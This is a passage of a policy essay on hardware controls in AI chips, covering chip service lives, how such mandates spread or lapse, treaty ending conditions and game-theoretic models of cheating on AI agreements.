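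With a growth factor of 2.3, the formula gives the old chips a share of about 11 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. With a growth factor of 1.3, it would take 8.6 and 12.4 years to reach the same shares.

Measuring raw computing power may understate how quickly old chips' share of capacity shrinks for some kinds of work. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. If that growth continued for three years, the chips in use at the start would supply only about 1 per cent of the capacity at the end.

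### How long owners keep their chips

The formula assumes that owners never scrap chips. If they scrapped them after three years, a control would end quickly even with slow growth, so the chips' service life matters too.

Company accounts give a first indication of how long AI chips stay in use. Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it, and Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years for their AI hardware. In late 2024 Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early, which cost it about $920 million that quarter, and blamed the pace of technology, particularly in AI, according to the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta, by contrast, lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, starting in January 2025. This cut its depreciation expense for the year by $2.92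 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Because a longer assumed life raises reported profits, these periods are weak evidence of how long the chips will run.

Fortune also quotes an analyst, Brightman, who thinks the real lives of chips are much shorter. He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. That is a sensible test for someone deciding whether to invest, but an owner has already paid for the chip and will probably keep using it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, unless they need the space and power for something better.

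At present the earnings far exceed the running costs. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The chip draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre's total consumption is roughly twice that of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for one H100 would cost about $1,200, while a full year's rent at the September price would be almost $29,000. The rent could fall by 90 per cent and still cover the electricity, though the owner also has to pay for staff and repairs.

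The dates when cloud companies withdrew older chips are better evidence of how long chips last than the companies' accounts. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft stopped offering Nvidia's K80 after about seven years. Microsoft withdrew the V100 after eight years, and Google withdrew the P100 in September 2026 after nine, though all three models still worked.

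Few chips seem to wear out sooner. Zeoli reports that technicians on one research cluster replaced 0.36 per cent of the A100s and 0.82 per cent of the H100s per year. The H100 rate is based on only about two replacements in five months, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But even at 2 per cent a year, about 85 per cent of the chips would still be working after eight years.

### Shortages and second-hand chips

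Old chips have become more valuable in 2026. By October, H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January, and even A100 rents had gone up, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. It found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent above what they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years.

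Resale prices also suggest that old chips stay useful for years. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that used A100s and H100s sell for far more than they would if they lost value evenly over three or five years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now says that a cycle once thought to last four years probably lasts eight or more. He has an interest in persuading customers that his products last, but some buyers are evidently planning on long use. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* notes that the cloud company has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chips were deployed.

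The main cause is a shortage of new chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Six months earlier, most observers had expected rents for old chips to fall steeply. A drop in demand or a surge in supply would push rents down again. A shortage of electricity could also lead data centres to replace old chips, because more efficient ones can do more work with the same power supply. But some older buildings can't easily house the newest equipment, which gives their owners a reason to keep the chips they have.

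If service lives stay at seven to nine years, the last controlled chips sold in 2035 would run until about 2042 to 2044. If total computing power grows quickly, these chips would make up a negligible share of it long before then. If it grows slowly, they might matter until they stop running. A shortage of new chips would make this more likely, because it would slow growth and encourage owners to keep old chips.

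### Replacement can also spread a control

The larger objection is that replacing old chips removes a control only if the new chips lack it. If every new chip has the control, replacement spreads it at a speed given by the same formula. If no chips have the control at the start, the share of computing power under it after t years is 1 − g<sup>−t</sup>. At a growth factor (g) of 2.6, a rule that applied only to new chips would cover 94 per cent of the world's AI computing power within three years.

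A component can enter most new chips even sooner. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips in late 2024, and they largely replaced the H100 and H200 in its sales during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The designers of flexHEG want the guarantee processor to carry over from one generation of chips to the next. Petrie and Aarne propose an open-source block that several manufacturers could build into future network cards, other parts of the accelerator or a separate small chip on the same board. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. They also suggest standard interfaces so that the mechanism would work with new kinds of accelerator. Reusing the design is good engineering, because a control that had to be redesigned every two years would always lag behind new chips. It also means that manufacturers would do most of the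 work once and could then easily keep including the part.

Leaving the guarantee processor out could be harder. Engineers would have to change a design they had already tested, and customers' software might expect the processor to be there. The vendor might also want some of its parts to sell features by licence, and purchasing rules might still require the processor. The US stopped adding deliberate errors to GPS signals more than 18 years before it launched the first satellite that could not add them.

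### A mandate for one generation

Someone therefore has to decide to leave the control out, and the wording of the law determines who. An open-ended mandate might require a guarantee processor in every advanced AI chip sold from 2030. It would apply to chips not yet designed and end only if the legislature repealed it. The June wording of the Chip Security Act is open-ended in this way.

A mandate could instead cover only chips made from 2030 to 2032, about one generation of chips. The table shows the share of computing power with a guarantee processor under each version, assuming that no chip has one at the start of 2030, that owners scrap no chips, and that manufacturers stop including the processor as soon as the law allows.

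| Yearly growth factor | End of 2032, either mandate | End of 2035, one generation | End of 2035, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 94% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 1.3 | 54% | 25% | 79% |

The choice of mandate matters more when growth is fast. With growth at 2.6, the two laws produce the same result in 2032 but almost opposite results in 2035.

The one-generation mandate works like a sunset clause for new chips. To keep the control, a legislature would have to vote for it again with each generation, and if legislators could not agree on the terms, the next chips would be sold without it. As with other sunset clauses, this protection would be much weaker if a minister could extend the mandate by publishing a notice. Letting the mandate lapse would also not remove the control from chips already sold.

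A legislature would be under heavy pressure to renew. The newest chips are the most powerful, so a lapse would free the hardware that worried people most while older, weaker chips stayed restricted. Buyers who expected unrestricted chips in 2033 might also put off their 2032 purchases. A manufacturer would lose sales in the meantime, and might lobby for renewal or repeal just to end the uncertainty.

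The law would need to define a generation carefully. If it named a product line, the manufacturer could escape the mandate by renaming a chip. A definition based on the date of manufacture would be harder to evade, although a company could stockpile chips before the mandate began or delay production until it ended.

If changing a chip's design takes one to four years, a manufacturer would also have to decide between 2029 and 2032 what to put in its first 2033 chips, probably before it knows whether the legislature will renew the mandate. The cheapest precaution would be to include the guarantee processor in the new chips and switch it off. Even if the mandate then expired on time, every new chip would contain a dormant control.

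To prevent this, the law would have to do more than stop requiring the part. It could prohibit chips made after 2032 from containing an interlock that outside parties can operate, while still allowing features such as secure boot. Inspectors would still have to check that manufacturers complied, but they could start with the new design before production, when any change would apply to every chip.

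## Should chip controls be designed as temporary at all?

A law that keeps guarantee processors out of later chips makes sense only if lawmakers want the control to end. Some researchers think a lasting control would be safer. Others would restrict chips only during a dangerous period, let the hardware report on how chips are used but never block that use, or install no control hardware at all. They disagree about both values and facts that nobody yet knows.

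### A lasting framework

Aarne and Petrie argue for keeping the mechanism and changing the rules as needed. They think governments will not learn which AI risks are serious, or which limits work, until the dangers begin to appear. If the hardware were already installed, those who approve updates could respond with one. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate a treaty and build new chips while the danger grew.

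They also doubt that governments would leave AI alone without flexHEGs. In their view, major governments will accept something like a flexHEG only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons, and governments that believe this will impose some kind of oversight anyway. A shared mechanism could be more private and give other countries more influence than controls each government designed for itself. If chips enforced the rules reliably, most chips might need little tracking or inspection. Countries behind in AI would also keep some say over it, because the leading countries could not rewrite the rules without them.

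To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices.

This is a good argument if new dangers keep appearing. But a mechanism flexible enough to handle unforeseen dangers can also be used for purposes nobody foresaw. The purpose of American export controls changed from supplying a war to limiting inflation to containing the Soviet Union, and each new purpose gave Congress a reason to keep them.

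### A control for a dangerous period

Other people want restrictions only until developers know how to build very capable AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

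Such a short slowdown would not need permanent hardware, and hardware would probably arrive too late to help. By the estimates Ansari cites, a mechanism begun now would not reach wide coverage until the 2030s. Amodei instead wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. He would keep the evaluators permanently, even after the slowdown ended. If a company later ended the arrangement, no control mechanism would remain in the chips.

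Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a much longer halt, which could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft agreement to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitored every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

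The draft is meant to be temporary, but Article XV gives it unlimited duration. A country may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before it leaves, it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other countries could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

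Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. AI safety researchers might need years of success at solving safety problems and broad agreement that their methods worked. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Amendments would require consensus on an executive council, which would start with only the United States and China, so either could stop the other from relaxing the agreement.

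Even this long halt would not necessarily involve off-switches in chips. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the data centres, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could reduce the need for inspections. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches only as an option for countries worried that others might withdraw.

### Verification without enforcement

Chips could also report how they are used without being able to block that use. Fortune (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies published a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such tools would not need an off-switch, because governments could punish companies that broke the rules.

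The designers of flexHEG make some of the best arguments for stopping at verification. Under the verification agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe, states use their chips to prove they are keeping to agreed limits. If one state stops, the others retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits too. Chip owners always know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. Aarne and Petrie conclude that such an agreement would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse power.

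They also think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips verified compliance rather than enforced the rules. Suppose chips enforce the rules, and country A secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the restrictions on its own. Country B's chips would stay restricted while its engineers looked for a similar flaw, and A would pull ahead. If the chips only reported how they were used, B could drop its own limits on the day it caught A cheating.

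The disadvantage is that every state would keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapsed, all of them could immediately use it for forbidden work, whereas enforced rules would slow the collapse. Verification would also be inadequate if a cheater could win or cause a disaster within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie do not find that particularly plausible at present.

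Verification leaves less power behind only if the hardware has no interlock that an update could later use to block work.

### No mechanism at all

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* (2024) that the United States should reject such controls altogether. He was responding to two American reports that proposed operating licences for AI chips. He expected the licensing mechanism to raise costs without giving customers anything they wanted, and to make foreign buyers fear that Washington could shut down their data centres.

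Castro pointed out that American officials were already worried about Chinese control of TikTok, drones, connected cars and port cranes, so they could hardly expect other countries, even allies, to accept American control of their computers. He argued that lost sales would leave American chip makers with less money for research while China developed its own supply. He was less critical of a narrower proposal to limit which chips could communicate with one another, which he expected to be much less controversial.

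China's questioning of Nvidia in 2025 supports his prediction about foreign distrust. His argument is more about trade than permanence, but rejecting the mechanism would also avoid the problem of permanence, because there would be nothing to retire.

Castro's argument is strongest against a control run by one country, because an agreement that covered American and Chinese chips equally would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. He also offers no other way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so his argument will not persuade someone who thinks one is likely.

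### The conflict between commitment and exit

A treaty partner wants assurance that its rival cannot suddenly abandon the rules, while a chip owner wants to know that they will end. For Aarne and Petrie, one advantage of enforcement is that no state could abandon the rules overnight. A state able to make its own chips could still do so gradually by producing them without guarantee processors, but other states would have time to react.

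In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), David Dalrymple wanted the hardware to allow both rapid changes to the rules and permanent limits on future rules. Governments could update the rules as often as every ten minutes in an emergency.

An expiry that released the chips on a date no update could change would support both assurances, but the governments could not extend the control if AI were still dangerous then. They would have to decide whether the promise of release or the power to extend matters more.

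### When breaking an agreement pays

Commitment matters because each government may be tempted to cheat. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states. Both start by keeping to an agreement, which is worth 1 to each of them. If either is caught cheating, the agreement collapses and they race to build powerful AI. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. The agreement is stable if:

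value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the first defector's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74.

The 10 per cent figure is a judgement based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

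The result is more sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.56. A greater danger makes cheating less attractive. With winning worth 1.5, a catastrophe risk above one-third would make cheating a bad bet even for a state certain to win if both survived. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, or two-thirds here, but their inequality implies 1 minus that fraction.)

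The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because a government would presumably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, for example, the limit would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

Fast detection reduces the first defector's head start. If the other side notices immediately, the defector's chance of winning stays close to one-half, well below 0.74. This is why Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable than enforcement, where a state that escaped the rules could race against rivals still bound by them.

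### How a known end date weakens cooperation

In the model, the agreement could last forever. If both states instead know when it will end and expect an even race to follow, each has a one-half chance of winning, so the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675, to each. On the agreement's last day, a state that keeps to it can expect only that much, so it would do better by cheating if cheating raised its chance of winning even slightly above one-half.

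The temptation to cheat grows as the agreement nears its end. If governments value each year 5 per cent less than the year before, the limit is about 0.65 with 20 years left, 0.60 with ten and 0.55 with five. If the first defector's actual chance of winning is 0.6, cheating becomes worthwhile once the limit falls below that, about ten and a half years before the end.

Both governments can foresee this. A 20-year agreement would therefore effectively last only nine and a half years, and with so little time left, both would benefit from cheating immediately. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Real governments are unlikely to follow it so strictly, but they would have a reason to prepare for the race long before the agreement officially ends.

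An uncertain end date can avoid this problem. Suppose the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, so it still lasts 20 years on average. The limit then stays at about 0.62. That is slightly lower than at the start of the fixed 20-year agreement, but neither state can reason backwards from a known final year. If the first defector's chance of winning is 0.6, both states do better to keep cooperating.

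No government would choose the date for lifting AI restrictions by lottery, but a condition based on evidence could have a similar effect if nobody knew when it would be met. Once the condition was nearly met, though, people could predict when the restrictions would end, and the temptation would return.

How much harm an end date does also depends on what the two states expect to follow the agreement. If they expected a race for dominance, they would be tempted to start it before the agreement ended, even if AI had become completely safe. The end date would do much less harm if they expected a new agreement to preserve the balance of power. Under the new agreement they might, for instance, give up enforcement but continue to verify limits on military AI.

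Enforcement hardware would make early cheating harder, because chips would stay restricted until the last day. But a government could still stockpile unregistered chips, build power stations and recruit researchers before then. An end date would therefore be less of a problem for rules enforced by hardware than for a purely legal promise.

### Fixed dates, evidence and rising majorities

A fixed date is the simplest ending condition because nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed. If the date cannot change, the controls end even if the governments are deadlocked. But the governments must choose the date before they know how AI will develop.

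A treaty's legal duration can also be a poor guide to how long it lasts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The 1987 treaty banning most American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Both examples appear in an earlier version of the MIRI proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

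A condition based on evidence fits the purpose better, but someone has to decide whether it has been met. In the later MIRI draft, the United States and China would ultimately decide together, and the restrictions would continue if they disagreed. A country that was behind in AI might never admit that the danger had passed, because lifting the restrictions would let its rival move further ahead.

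A halt would also limit the evidence about whether safety methods work. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in very advanced systems, which the agreement would forbid anyone to build. Researchers could spend ten years solving problems in weaker systems without convincing a sceptic that their methods would work in stronger ones.

Governments could reverse the burden of proof, so that the control ended unless judges found that the danger remained. The earlier MIRI draft uses this approach for emergency changes. Under it, the head of an international agency could immediately tighten the limits on training or on the size of unmonitored clusters, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. A deadlock on the council would end the emergency change, but not the treaty's ordinary restrictions.

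A less familiar option is to require a larger majority at each renewal. Five governments might need three votes to extend a control in 2033, four in 2036 and all five in 2039. Suppose each government votes independently, with a 95 per cent chance of supporting renewal if the danger is obvious and a 50 per cent chance if it is doubtful.

| Votes needed | Renewal passes if the danger is obvious | Renewal passes if it is doubtful |
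|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99.9% | 50% |
| Four of five | 98% | 19% |
| Five of five | 77% | 3% |

Requiring larger majorities over time would make it difficult to keep a control that had lost support. But requiring all five votes would end even an obviously necessary control almost a quarter of the time, and a single government that expected to win a race could end the control alone. Capping the requirement at four votes would avoid most of this risk while still blocking most doubtful renewals.

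Like a loosen-only rule, the schedule would have to be in a part of the chip that no update could change. Votes on set dates would also bring back some of the end-date problem, because states would prepare in case the next renewal failed.

| Ending condition | Who judges | Result of deadlock | Effect on earlier cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date with no extension | Nobody | The control ends on time | Weakens it as the date approaches |
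| Ends on evidence of safety | The parties, or experts they appoint | The control continues | Small until the end is in sight |
| Continues only on evidence of danger | The parties, or experts they appoint | The control ends | Weakens it before each review |
| Renewal by rising majorities | Each government separately | The control ends | Weakens it most before the later votes |

Enforcement and verification could end under different rules. Governments could let the power to stop chips expire unless there was evidence of danger, or unless a larger majority voted for it at each renewal. Verification could continue until they had evidence of safety. If governments deadlocked, they would lose the power to stop chips, which is the more dangerous of the two, but each side could still see what the other was doing.

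### How long the danger lasts

Amodei's "extra year or two" and MIRI's possible decades imply very different controls. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland also thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter.

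If Amodei is right, governments could rely on evaluators and avoid putting controls in chips. If Lifland or the MIRI team is right, a temporary control might need to last through several generations of chips.

A longer halt would also put pressure on governments to widen the control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level falls to a third each year. Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At that rate, a system that takes 16 H100s to train today would take about five after one year and less than one after three. Controls on data centres would gradually lose their effect unless governments extended them to ordinary computers or restricted research into better methods. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research, though they recognise that this is controversial.

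### Whether governments could rebuild the control in time

Someone who thinks governments could quickly restore a control has less reason to keep it. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that unless governments and companies prepare in advance to slow AI development, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

This is a strong argument for preparation, but governments could prepare without keeping a working off-switch in every chip. They could keep tested designs, trained inspectors and records of where chips are. They could probably send evaluators back into companies within months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that replacing enforcement hardware would take years, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the danger could return suddenly, retiring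 enforcement hardware is therefore much riskier than ending an evaluator programme.

### How likely abuse is

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that tracking chips and monitoring researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed them could gain unrivalled power. As few as one to ten people might control such a system. They propose reducing the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

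Even if they are right about the race, this comparison does not justify keeping the control after the danger has passed. The alternative would then no longer be an uncontrolled race to a dangerous technology, so governments should compare the risk that the control will be abused with the chance that the danger will return.

Nobody has good evidence for how likely a chip control is to be abused or how likely the danger is to return, so the figures here are invented. If the chance of serious abuse were 2 per cent each year, the chance of at least one case would be about 10 per cent over five years and 45 per cent over 30. If the danger had a 1 per cent chance of returning each year, and the control would always prevent the resulting catastrophe, keeping the control would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than twice as much harm as the abuse. Someone who fears human extinction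 would easily believe that it would, while someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident might not.
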